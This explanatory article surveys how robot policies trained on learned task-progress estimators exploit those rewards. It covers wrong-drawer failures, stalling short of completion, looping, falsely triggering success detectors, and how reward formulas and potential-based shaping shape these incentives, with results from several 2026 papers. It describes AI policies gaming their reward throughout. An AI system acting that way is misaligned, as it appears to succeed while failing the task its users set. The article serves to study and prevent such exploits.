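# Exploitation of learned task-progress estimators used as robot rewards

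## Progress estimators and how robots are trained on them

A progress estimator is a machine-learning model that takes camera images of a robot at work and a written description of the task, and outputs a number for how far the task has advanced, usually between 0 (not begun) and 1 (done). Robotics researchers use these estimators mainly to train robots' control programs. The number serves as the reward, which is the quantity the control program learns to increase. Because the estimator only approximates real progress, the control program can also learn behaviour that increases the number without completing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call each such behaviour an exploit.

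### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A robot arm in front of a cabinet with three drawers is instructed to open the middle one. The program that chooses the arm's movements is the *policy*. It receives the current camera images and outputs the next short burst of motion, repeating this until the attempt ends. One recorded attempt is a *rollout*. A *reward* is a numerical grade for a rollout, or for each step of it. *Reinforcement learning* repeats a cycle in which the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the rollouts receive rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions in highly rewarded rollouts more likely.

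The example comes from an experiment in *CriticHack* (2026), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a policy to open a middle drawer in a simulator. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. The simulator tracks the exact position of every drawer, so they could count a success whenever the robot opened the middle one at least 54 mm. A measurement like this, which doesn't depend on a learned judge, is a *completion signal*. Before any reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the middle drawer and instead pulled the upper one, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Luo and colleagues call these *wrong-object failures*.

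### Why completion alone teaches slowly

The obvious reward is the completion signal, which is 1 if the middle drawer is open at the end and 0 otherwise. It works on this task. At a success rate of 17.2%, a round of 126 rollouts contains about 22 successes for the algorithm to reinforce, and Luo and colleagues raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points using this reward alone.

If a task chains five steps, each as hard as opening that drawer, and the steps succeed independently, the policy completes all five about once in 6,600 attempts. A training run of 5,040 rollouts would then contain, on average, less than one success. Every failed rollout earns the same zero, including one that finished four steps and failed the fifth. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a terminal signal carries no information about whether a given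 action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) ran reinforcement learning on 12 simulated kitchen tasks. Policies rewarded only for completing a task solved none of them, even when given the simulator's exact state instead of images. With a *dense reward*, which is given at every step, the success rate was 40%.

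Engineers have long written dense rewards by hand. For the drawer, the reward might be the distance the drawer has moved minus the distance between the gripper and the middle handle. Both distances are available in a simulator, but not in a real kitchen. Folding a towel needs a different formula, and an engineer has to work out what "nearly folded" means in coordinates. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this effort grows with every task a general-purpose policy takes on. A progress estimator would replace all of these formulas with one model that needs only a camera and a sentence describing the task.

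### The simplest way to train one

The basic recipe uses nothing but recordings of successful attempts, usually with a person steering the robot.

1. Take a successful video with T frames. Say the arm opens the middle drawer in 200 frames.
2. Label frame t with t/T. Frame 50 gets 0.25, frame 100 gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1.
3. Feed a neural network the frames up to t and the instruction, and have it output a number.
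4. Adjust the network to shrink the gap between its output and the label, and repeat over every frame of every video.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, write this as a loss, the quantity that training pushes down. With $R(o_{1:t}, z)$ for the network's output on the first t frames under instruction z, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2$$

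The first sum is the recipe above. The second pairs an unrelated video with the same instruction and pushes the output towards 0. Without the second sum, the network could do well on the first without using the instruction. But an unrelated video will usually differ from the instructed task in many ways besides which drawer moves, so the second sum may not teach the network to tell the middle drawer from the upper one.

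Progress labels take little work to produce because they come from the frame count, so nobody has to look at frame 100 and decide how open the drawer is. Zhang and colleagues needed only about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, on top of a large public collection of robot videos. But a network that receives the position of every frame in the sequence can predict progress without using the pictures, so the researchers marked the position of only the first frame.

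The label is still in use. *Robometer* (2026) introduces a general-purpose reward model of the same name, whose progress target for expert demonstrations is t/T, sorted into ten bins. *Event2Reward* (2026) assigns the same kind of label between the start and completion of successful segments, and describes it as a numerical proxy for progress.

All of these assume that later frames are closer to completion. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits this into two assumptions, that progress never goes backwards and that it advances at an even pace. A smooth demonstration of opening a drawer satisfies the first but may not fit the second. If the arm spends half the demonstration reaching for the handle, the label is 0.5 before the drawer has moved. Demonstrations with slips and retries fit neither assumption well. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a network trained only on successes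 may give high scores to failures, which are common while a policy is still learning.

### Five quantities under one name

Progress is only one of the things such models output. The survey by Liang and colleagues covers 114 methods, and their outputs answer different questions:

- An absolute progress score places the present moment on a scale for the whole task, for example 0.7 when the middle drawer is halfway out.
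- A signed change compares two frames, and is positive if the task advanced between them and negative if the drawer slid back.
- A preference ranks one rollout above another without grading either.
- A success probability is the estimated chance that the task is complete.
- An expected return is the total reward that a particular policy can still hope to collect from here on.

Papers call all of them rewards, but the difference matters when something goes wrong. If the arm opens the middle drawer and then knocks it shut, a sound progress score should fall. An expected return may correctly hardly change if the policy is good at reopening the drawer.

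Some models return several of these at once. Robometer, for example, has separate outputs for progress, success and preference. In their main drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues used its success probability at the last frame as the reward, and they tried its progress output in a separate set of runs. A result about "the Robometer reward" therefore applies to one output and needs checking before it is applied to the others.

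### Where the idea came from

The first widely used progress estimators measured distance to a goal. VIP (Ma et al., 2022) learned from first-person videos of people, with no robot data. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance between these numbers and those for a goal image tends to shrink as a task proceeds. To train a robot to open a drawer, a user supplies a photograph of the open drawer, and the robot earns a reward at each step based on how much that step reduces the distance. *LIV* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) extended the method to language. Its model, trained on 90,000 captioned clips of people in kitchens, can measure the distance from a video frame to a sentence or a picture.

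*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) presented GVL, which drops the special training. It prompts an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to give a completion percentage for each of 30 frames. GVL shuffles all the frames except the first. When the researchers kept them in order, the model tended to output steadily rising percentages whatever the video showed.

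Newer models have largely replaced these three, though 2026 papers still use LIV and GVL as baselines. The newer models are trained specifically on robot videos from many tasks, and include ReWiND from 2025 and RoboReward and Robometer from 2026. Liang and colleagues report that Robometer's dataset contains more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms.

### Value-order correlation

GVL also left the field its most common yardstick. Ma and colleagues wanted to test an estimator on hundreds of tasks without training a policy for each, and nobody had labels for true progress. What they did have was the order of the frames. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the rank correlation between the estimator's scores and that order. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that every later frame scored higher than every earlier one. If five successive frames get 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, one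 neighbouring pair is out of order and the VOC is 0.9. (Some later papers use ordinary linear correlation under the same name, so figures from different papers do not always compare.)

A high VOC on successful videos shows little more than that the scores rise over time. Scores that rose steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 over the whole task would get a perfect 1, as would scores that only tracked elapsed time. When Ma and colleagues left the frames unshuffled, the VOC values were inflated and about the same for failed attempts as for successful ones.

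The choice of test videos is another problem. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on clean successes, leaving out recoveries and failures. This is sensible because the metric can be wrong on those rollouts. If the drawer slides shut and the estimator correctly lowers its score, its VOC can fall, as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) notes. VOC is therefore unreliable when progress doesn't increase with time, which is when one would want to know whether the estimator works.

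A low VOC on a good video is more useful because it serves as a warning. GVL scored only 0.09 on a real drawer-opening task, where the overhead camera lacked the resolution to show how far the drawer had opened. Ma and colleagues then used GVL's scores to weight the examples used to train a policy by imitation. That policy opened the drawer in 4 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a policy trained without the weighting. Ten trials each are too few to conclude much from the difference, but the weighting showed no benefit.

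### What makes an error an exploit

Every estimator makes mistakes. One kind is a *false positive*, an undeserved high score, such as 0.8 for a rollout in which the arm wrongly opens the upper drawer. When the estimator is only used to grade a fixed collection of videos, the harm from these errors is proportional to how often such videos appear, and scores that are too high partly cancel out scores that are too low.

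In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the videos that the estimator grades, and each update makes highly graded behaviour more common. Behaviour that the estimator overrates therefore spreads, while behaviour that it underrates tends to disappear. An *exploit* is behaviour that raises the learned reward without a matching gain in the task. It differs from an ordinary estimation error because training finds it by trying variations in behaviour and keeping those that raise the reward. This can happen without the policy intending to cheat or having a model of the estimator.

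VIP's evaluation contains an early case of exploitation. Ma and colleagues used a planner that tries out batches of candidate movements in the simulator and steers towards those with the highest reward. When they gave it more candidates per step, success rose to 44% with VIP's reward but often fell with rewards from the other image representations they tested. The rewards had not changed, but the planner had become better at finding movements that scored well.

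The drawer experiment shows the same thing with a policy in training. Luo and colleagues kept Robometer *frozen*, meaning they did not update it while the policy trained against it. Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. Five runs on the completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, a change small enough to be noise. Before this training, the policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, and Robometer's high scores for those attempts were estimation errors. The exploit is the increase in these failures during training on Robometer, which training on the completion signal did not produce.

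Their explanation is that a behaviour spreads when it scores higher than the rollouts it can replace, even if it scores below successful ones. Most of the policy's failures on this task made little progress and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer scored higher than they did. The size of this advantage in reward depends on the formula that converts the estimator's scores into the policy's reward.

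## How the reward formula decides which errors pay

Luo and colleagues gave the reward only at the last frame in their main drawer experiments, so the policy could increase its reward only by changing how a rollout ended. Many training methods give a reward at every step. Depending on the formula, the policy can then also increase its reward by staying in one place, going back and forth or changing when the episode stops.

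### One estimator, five formulas

In a version of the drawer task with simplified numbers, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and ends early if the robot opens the middle drawer. The estimator's score after t steps, p(t), starts at 0, reaches 1 when the drawer is open, and can change by at most 0.05 per step. The estimator makes no mistakes here, so any exploit comes from the reward formula alone.

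The robot can do one of three things. It can finish, raising p by 0.05 at every step until the drawer is open at step 20. It can climb to 0.9 by step 18 and wait there for the other 82 steps. Or it can climb to 0.9 and then loop, going down to 0.5 and back up five times before resting at 0.9 for the last two steps. The total rewards are:

| Reward for each step | Finish | Wait at 0.9 | Loop between 0.5 and 0.9 |
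|---|---|---|---|
| Level: p(t+1) | 10.5 | 82.35 | 66.35 |
| Level minus a cost of 1 | −9.5 | −17.65 | −33.65 |
| Change: p(t+1) − p(t) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change, counted only when positive | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 for completion, plus potential-based shaping | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes no discounting and sets p to 0 when the episode ends, for reasons given below. An exploit is *derived* if it follows from arithmetic like this, and *observed* only if someone trained a policy and saw it happen.

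### Paying for the level

Under the level reward, the robot that finishes collects 0.05 + 0.10 + … + 1.00 = 10.5 before the episode ends. The robot that waits collects 8.55 on the way up and 82 × 0.9 = 73.8 afterwards, so stalling just short of success yields almost eight times as much reward as succeeding. This exploit follows from the reward formula and needs no error in the estimator. The highest-scoring rollout holds p at 0.95 until it completes the task on step 100, for a total of 86.5. A check of the success rate would not reveal that this policy takes five times as long as it needs to.

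The usual repair is to subtract a penalty at each step. With a penalty of 1, finishing earns −9.5 and waiting earns −17.65, so finishing is better. The two totals are equal at a penalty of about 0.9, and at 0.5 waiting still earns 32.35 while finishing earns 0.5. A penalty of 1 is safe against waiting because p never exceeds 1, so no step can earn more than 0.

Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning uses this form. The reward at each step is −1 plus the predicted progress. When the model detects success, the recipe drops the −1 for that step and ends the episode. But if every step lowers the total reward, the penalty also encourages the policy to end the episode quickly, whether or not the task is done. A robot that could trip a safety stop on its first step would lose 0.95 instead of 9.5.

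### Paying for change

If the reward at each step is the change in p, the total over N steps equals p(N) − p(0). Any rise in p that the robot later reverses cancels out, so loops add no reward. Starting from p = 0, a robot that finishes the task at p = 1.0 earns 1.0 in total, while one that stops and waits at p = 0.9 earns 0.9.

The 0.1 gained by finishing may be too small to justify a risky last step. If the robot is at 0.9, its final pull might open the drawer with probability q and otherwise jam it permanently, dropping p to 0. The expected change in p from trying is 0.1q − 0.9(1 − q), which equals q − 0.9. If the pull works less than 90% of the time, the policy gets more reward by leaving the drawer nearly open.

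Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive a related result for discounted rewards. Training algorithms usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With plain changes as the reward, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[p(t+1)-p(t)] = -p(0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}p(t)$$

The policy is therefore maximising a discounted sum of levels again, and Tan and colleagues conclude that it will stagnate rather than make a risky attempt to finish. That conclusion depends largely on the risk. In the worked example, where γ = 0.99 and the final pull is safe, finishing earns more (0.91) than waiting (0.83).

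When Tan and colleagues removed potential-based shaping from their method, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and they report that the policy learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there. This seems to be the clearest observed case of stalling on a learned progress score, though it rests on a single comparison.

A designer might also drop the negative changes, so that a noisy dip in the estimate doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Gains and losses then no longer cancel. In the example, the first climb earns 0.9, and each 16-step loop adds 0.4 because the drop in score isn't subtracted. Five loops bring the total to 2.9, compared with 1.0 for finishing. A motionless robot can also earn reward. If its score flickers between 0.50 and 0.52 on alternate frames, it rises 50 times in 100 steps and the robot earns 1.0, the same as for opening the drawer.

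Looping is an old problem with hand-written rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists this case along with a soccer-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Both exploits were observed, but neither involved a learned estimator. Looping to exploit a learned progress score seems to be undocumented, so it should count as derived rather than observed.

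### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping keeps a separate reward r for the task itself and adds a discounted change in the score:

$$r'(t)=r(t)+\beta\,[\gamma p(t+1)-p(t)]$$

Here β sets the weight of the added term. The γ in front of p(t+1) is what makes the discounted sum cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t[\gamma p(t+1)-p(t)]$$
$$=[\gamma p(1)-p(0)]+[\gamma^2p(2)-\gamma p(1)]+\dots+[\gamma^Np(N)-\gamma^{N-1}p(N-1)]$$
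$$=\gamma^N p(N)-p(0)$$

Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the total. The starting score p(0) is fixed before the policy acts, so the robot can affect the total only through the final score, p(N). If the program sets p(N) to 0 at the end of every episode, the policy can't change the total by stalling or looping.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved the general theorem. Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that assigns a number to each state of the environment. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Klassen sets out the proof in terms of Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Adding the shaping term changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action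 available in s, the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. This is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

The theorem has conditions:

- The reward r measures the real task.
- The potential depends only on the current state and does not change over time. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Devlin and Kudenko with a 2012 extension to potentials that vary with time.
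- With γ below 1, the process continues indefinitely. With γ = 1, every policy eventually reaches an end state that it cannot leave, where no more reward is available and the potential is 0.

Shaping changes when the reward arrives. In the worked example, the robot receives 0.05 as soon as it makes its first bit of progress. If it waits at 0.9 until time runs out, the reward for the last step is 0 − 0.9, which cancels everything it received earlier. A failed rollout that left the drawer nearly open therefore ends with the same total as one in which the arm never moved. The earlier reward can help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but an algorithm that uses only each rollout's undiscounted total learns nothing extra from it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2003 result that shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the learner's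 initial Q-values.

How much such a head start helps depends on the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to scaling.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses a learned reward model for shaping, on top of a binary success signal. Policies solved most of its tasks only with a dense reward or the learned shaping term, and never solved an assembly task. On an unfamiliar door-closing task, the model's score wrongly fell while an expert moved into position, then peaked when the door closed. Under a level reward, a policy would lose reward throughout that movement. Under shaping, the later rise cancels the fall, so the error can only mislead the learner along the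 way.

### When the episode stops early

Robot training episodes usually end at success or at a step limit, and the final term γ^N p(N) then stays in the total reward unless the program removes it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small counterexample. From one state, an agent can move to an end state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or to one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state whose original reward is 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

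The leftover term also brings back the incentive to stall. The risky final pull shows this when completion earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and β = 1. If the program leaves the final score in place, trying is worth 1.1q − 0.9(1 − q) compared with waiting, where q is the chance that the pull works, so the policy should try only if q is above 45%. If the program sets the final potential to 0, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Under Grześ's rule, the potential must be 0 wherever a rollout stops, including at a step limit. The same state can keep its normal potential in rollouts that continue through it.

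Setting the last shaping *reward* to 0, rather than the last potential, isn't enough. The sum then stops one step earlier and leaves γ^(N−1) p(N−1), so a robot that waits at 0.9 keeps its 0.9. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, adds signed progress changes to a sparse task reward and sets the shaping contribution to 0 on terminal transitions, including timeouts. Its shaping can therefore still favour some unfinished states over others. This weakness is inferred from Grześ's argument, and it is mild in the worked example, where finishing still earns 1.95 against 0.9 for waiting. *AtomicRL* also anneals the weight of the shaping over training, which should reduce the distortion. *Event2Reward* sets the potential itself to 0 at absorbing end states.

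### When the score depends on the video so far

The theorem treats the potential as a function of the current state, but Zhang and colleagues argue that progress depends on history and cannot always be judged from one image. Many estimators therefore use the video up to the present. The score in *Robo-Dopamine* averages three estimates, one of which adds up the predicted changes since the start. Two rollouts can reach the same arrangement of objects but receive different scores.

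A history-dependent score still can't change a rollout's total if the program sets the final potential to 0, because the sum above cancels for any sequence of numbers. But the terms cancel only if the p(t) subtracted at one step equals the p(t) added at the step before. If the program recomputes the score for frame t from a longer clip, or with an estimator that has since been updated, the two values can differ and the policy can gain the difference as reward.

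The proof about individual actions also depends on subtracting the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state. This condition can fail if the learner receives only the current images while the estimator receives the whole video. The same images can then have different potentials, and the learner may attribute the difference to its actions. Including the history in the definition of the state restores the theorem, but the learner then needs access to that history.

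### When there is no true reward underneath

Shaping preserves the best policy for any reward r. If r comes from the estimator, shaping preserves that policy even if it exploits the estimator's errors.

To train without a person watching, Tan and colleagues give the completion reward of 1 whenever the estimated progress reaches 0.95. An attempt that fails by using the wrong object but scores 0.96 would earn the full reward, and under the theorem the incentive to produce such failures would remain. Their optional confidence check limits how far an unreliable estimate can move the score, but the completion reward still depends on the same model.

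*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) goes further and uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as the policy's task reward, citing the invariance theorem in support. But with r = 0, every policy is optimal before shaping, so the theorem guarantees only that every policy is still optimal afterwards. Anything useful that the policy learns must come from the leftover score at the end of an episode or from the learner's imperfect estimates of future reward. In the first case, the policy learns to end in states that the estimator rates highly, and the theorem gives no protection against states that it overrates. The method can still work if the ratings are good, and ProgAgent keeps updating its estimator to lower the scores of non-expert behaviour.

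### Ending the episode on a learned success detector

The episodes so far have ended only on real success or at the step limit. Physical robots often have no completion signal, so a learned success detector ends the episode instead. A false positive then adds reward and also ends the rollout, so the robot doesn't have to finish the task.

The formula also determines whether the policy benefits from triggering the success detector falsely. Suppose that opening the upper drawer triggers the detector at step 12, with p at 0.6. Under the level reward, the policy earns only 3.9, far less than by waiting, so the reward favors avoiding the detector. With a penalty of 1 per step, it earns −8.1, which is better than the −9.5 for opening the correct drawer in 20 steps. Under potential-based shaping with the detector's output as r, γ = 0.99 and a final potential of 0, the false success earns 0.90 and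 the real one 0.83, because the false one comes sooner. These incentives are calculated from the formulas, but researchers have observed false termination in training.

*Robometer* reports a real-robot experiment where another reward model, RoboReward, supplied both the reward and the success detection. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which caused premature resets and reinforced the wrong behaviour. Success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, and from 20% to 85% when Robometer supplied both. On a two-stage task, where detected success also moved the robot on to the next stage, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer. Each figure comes from 20 evaluation trials. Because RoboReward had two roles, the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from stopping early and how much from the inflated reward.

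Robometer's own detector has the same weakness on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues applied its published threshold, a success probability above 0.6, to 4,464 recorded rollouts. The detector fired on 89.4% of wrong-object failures and 73.4% of successes. It also fired earlier on the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Each step carries a penalty, so stopping earlier leaves a higher total. Under the recipe's reward, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only about one time in eight.

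The rollouts came from training runs that used Robometer's final success probability as the reward. Those runs may already have favoured failures that the detector misclassifies as successes, so the rate could be lower for an untrained policy. However, wrong-object failures also rose when Luo and colleagues trained policies from a separate starting point on the recipe's return.

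## The case for general-purpose reward models

Robometer's errors on the drawer task involve one instruction in one simulated scene. Developers of general-purpose reward models claim more broadly that a single model, trained once on data from many robots, can grade attempts at new tasks well enough for policies to improve at them. They expect broader training data to reduce the model's errors, and they judge a reward model mainly by whether robots trained with it improve.

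### Making failures out of successes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a shortage of failures in robot data. Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations, which they treat as successes. A model trained only on these could be right every time by giving every video the top score. They therefore created examples of failure from the successful videos in two ways.

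Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove. The same video would show complete failure if the instruction had been to clean the pot, and partial progress if it had been to put the pepper on a shelf, since the robot at least moved the pepper. A vision-language model describes the video, a language model proposes instructions like these with suitable grades, and a final automated check discards pairs in which the grade doesn't fit. Because the video stays the same, the reward model can get all the grades right only by using the instruction. The unrelated videos in the ReWiND recipe don't force the model to use the instruction to the same extent. Relabelling could even cover the wrong-drawer case if the language model happened to propose "open the upper drawer" for a video of the robot opening the middle one.

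Clipping keeps the instruction but ends the video early, at set points. If the video ends while the pepper is still in the gripper, the task is unfinished.

The grade runs from 1 to 5 and describes only the final state. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress, but the final state still violates a major requirement or several requirements. A 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the robot has met every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after experiments on three simulated tasks, where policies learned much faster from predicted progress grades than from predictions of success or failure. A continuous score worked about as well, but people find five grades easier to apply consistently.

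The training set has 45,072 examples. People checked every grade in the test set, and the final version has 2,831 examples whose task descriptions don't occur in the training data. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of RoboReward, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, from the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The larger one had the lowest average error of the 22 models they tested, at 0.67 of a grade.

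Training without the artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45. But relabelling and clipping also produced many of the test examples, which favours a model trained on such examples. The test set also includes examples from RoboArena, a collection in which policies failed naturally and people graded the results. On those examples, leaving out the artificial failures made almost no difference, although both versions had trained on other RoboArena videos.

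### RoboReward on a real robot

Lee and colleagues then trained a WidowX robot arm on two new tasks: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. The starting policy had learned many tasks by imitation. The training algorithm, DSRL, keeps this policy fixed and learns to choose the random noise from which the policy generates each motion. Training therefore selects among movements that the starting policy can already produce.

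Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length attempts, and the reward came only at the end of an attempt. One comparison used a person's verdict as the reward. Another used grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about physical scenes. The success rates, each from 20 trials, were:

| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
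| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward gave most of the benefit of a human judge on the drawer task and about two thirds of it on the monkey task. With Gemini, successes on the drawer task rose from 2 in 20 to 9 in 20, which suggests that its grades were useful, although Lee and colleagues describe the gain as minimal.

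The RoboReward paper also compared versions of a reward model at different stages of training, in simulation. The more accurate versions produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. The paper concludes that accuracy on recorded videos is a meaningful guide to how useful a reward will be. Its claims cover short tasks, and it reports that accuracy varies widely between robots and scenes, including for RoboReward itself.

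### Learning from failures that nobody graded

RoboReward needs a grade for every training video. Demonstrations are easy to grade, but an attempt in which the robot reaches for a cup, knocks it over and partly recovers has no obvious percentage of progress. Robometer's training method avoids this problem by comparing videos. People can usually tell that a demonstration is better than a failed attempt at the same task, even when they can't say how much progress the failed attempt made.

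*Robometer* trains a 4-billion-parameter model on RBM-1M, a million-trajectory dataset that includes demonstrations, videos of people, simulated rollouts and many failures. The model scores progress and success for each frame of a video. Given two videos, it also outputs the probability that one of them completes the instruction better.

Training adds up a loss for each of these outputs. If the model gives probability P to the video that really is better, the preference loss is −log P. That is about 0.11 for P = 0.9 and 1.6 for P = 0.2, so training pushes P towards 1. The training program can tell which video is better in three kinds of pair without asking a person to compare them:

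- Both videos have the same instruction, but one is a demonstration and the other a failure. The demonstration is better. Where a dataset already includes partial progress scores, the video with the higher score is better.
- The videos show different tasks, and the instruction belongs to one of them. The matching video is better, and the other also gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
- Both come from one demonstration, but one has a section played backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. The version that runs forwards is better.

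Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. A failure video without a progress label affects training only through these comparisons. It can still improve the progress score because the same network compares videos and predicts progress, so what it learns about recognising failures is available for both tasks.

In tests on simulated tasks, a model trained only to predict progress on 1,709 successful demonstrations gave successes a final score that was on average 0.11 higher than for failures. Adding comparisons increased the gap to 0.22, and adding 1,929 failed rollouts increased it to 0.46. For models trained on the full dataset and tested on videos from new scenes, comparisons raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.32, while value-order correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. Comparisons therefore helped the models separate successes from failures, an improvement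 that value-order correlation, the usual metric, barely reflects.

### Robometer as an automatic judge

The online training in *Robometer* started from π0, a pretrained general-purpose robot policy, and again used DSRL. Robometer also ended the episodes, so a person only had to reset the scene. The rise from 20% to 85% reported earlier was for putting a bowl on a table, and took 10,000 steps, or about 45 minutes. The two-stage task was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. A separate vision-language model split the instruction into these stages.

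The team also trained policies on fixed recordings from an SO-101 arm, a robot absent from Robometer's training data. The recordings mixed good demonstrations with poor ones. On two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. This is evidence that the scores carry over to a new robot, but it is a weak test of exploitation. The policies produced no new behaviour for Robometer to score during training, so they couldn't discover and repeat rollouts that Robometer overrates.

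In the same online experiment, RoboReward rewarded wrong-object rollouts despite its training on relabelled instructions, and the policies trained on it did worse. The comparison may have put RoboReward at some disadvantage, however, because it used the 4-billion-parameter version, whereas Lee and colleagues used the larger one on their robot. Lee and colleagues also designed RoboReward to grade an attempt once, at the end, although its training included videos clipped to show unfinished attempts.

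*Robometer* reports that the policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid collisions and wrong objects. The main results are success rates, though, so they don't show how often each kind of failure remained. The paper also warns that Robometer may miss rare or subtle failures and can't detect a weak grip until the effect becomes visible.

### Reasoning before scoring

The robots in these online experiments already succeeded sometimes before training began. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which each policy started with random movements and had no demonstrations, with the learned score as its only reward.

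The SOLE-R1 model receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous score. Before giving each new score, it explains what has changed, whether the change helps or hurts, and what the robot still has to do. The progress score, between −100 and 100, is clipped and rescaled and used directly as the reward, which makes it a level reward. The incentive to wait just short of completion disappears if the episode continues after the task is done, because the finished state then keeps receiving the highest score.

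The progress data consist of 1.2 million written explanations from 41,000 videos. For simulated videos, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into demonstrations and calculated progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal, so these labels don't depend on elapsed time. For real videos, they based progress on the frame's position in the video and played some sections backwards. The model first learned to imitate the explanations and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scores close to the labels.

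The test covered 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real tabletop, with three training runs per task in simulation and one on the real robot. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 as the reward reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks. Policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini, the strongest general-purpose models, reached that level on 7 and 5 tasks, respectively. Policies trained with Robometer, RoboReward or ReWiND had almost no success except on Meta-World, a set of short simulated tabletop tasks, where they exceeded 40% success on four tasks.

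Schroeder and colleagues also compared the highest score each policy received with the highest true reward it achieved. Policies trained with rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini often received high scores even when they failed. The reward models mistook hidden objects for lifted ones, or a gripper close to an object for a successful grasp, and the policies learned to create those situations. In a manual review of 100 rollouts, false detection of success was the main error in 42% of failures with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 9% with SOLE-R1.

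SOLE-R1's failures more often came from scores that stayed low or flat. It missed brief contacts, for example, or gave low scores when it was unclear whether the gripper held the object. Conservative scoring makes a reward harder to exploit, but it can also leave the policy with too little signal to learn from.

The written reasoning doesn't seem to be the main protection against exploits. When Schroeder and colleagues removed it, the scores became flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of a useful signal. Exploits increased when they trained without the non-expert rollouts or without the general data on spatial relations and changes between images. They caution that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar situations.

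### Improving the instruction instead of the model

A general-purpose model might also make fewer mistakes with a better task instruction. Demo2Reward, from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged.

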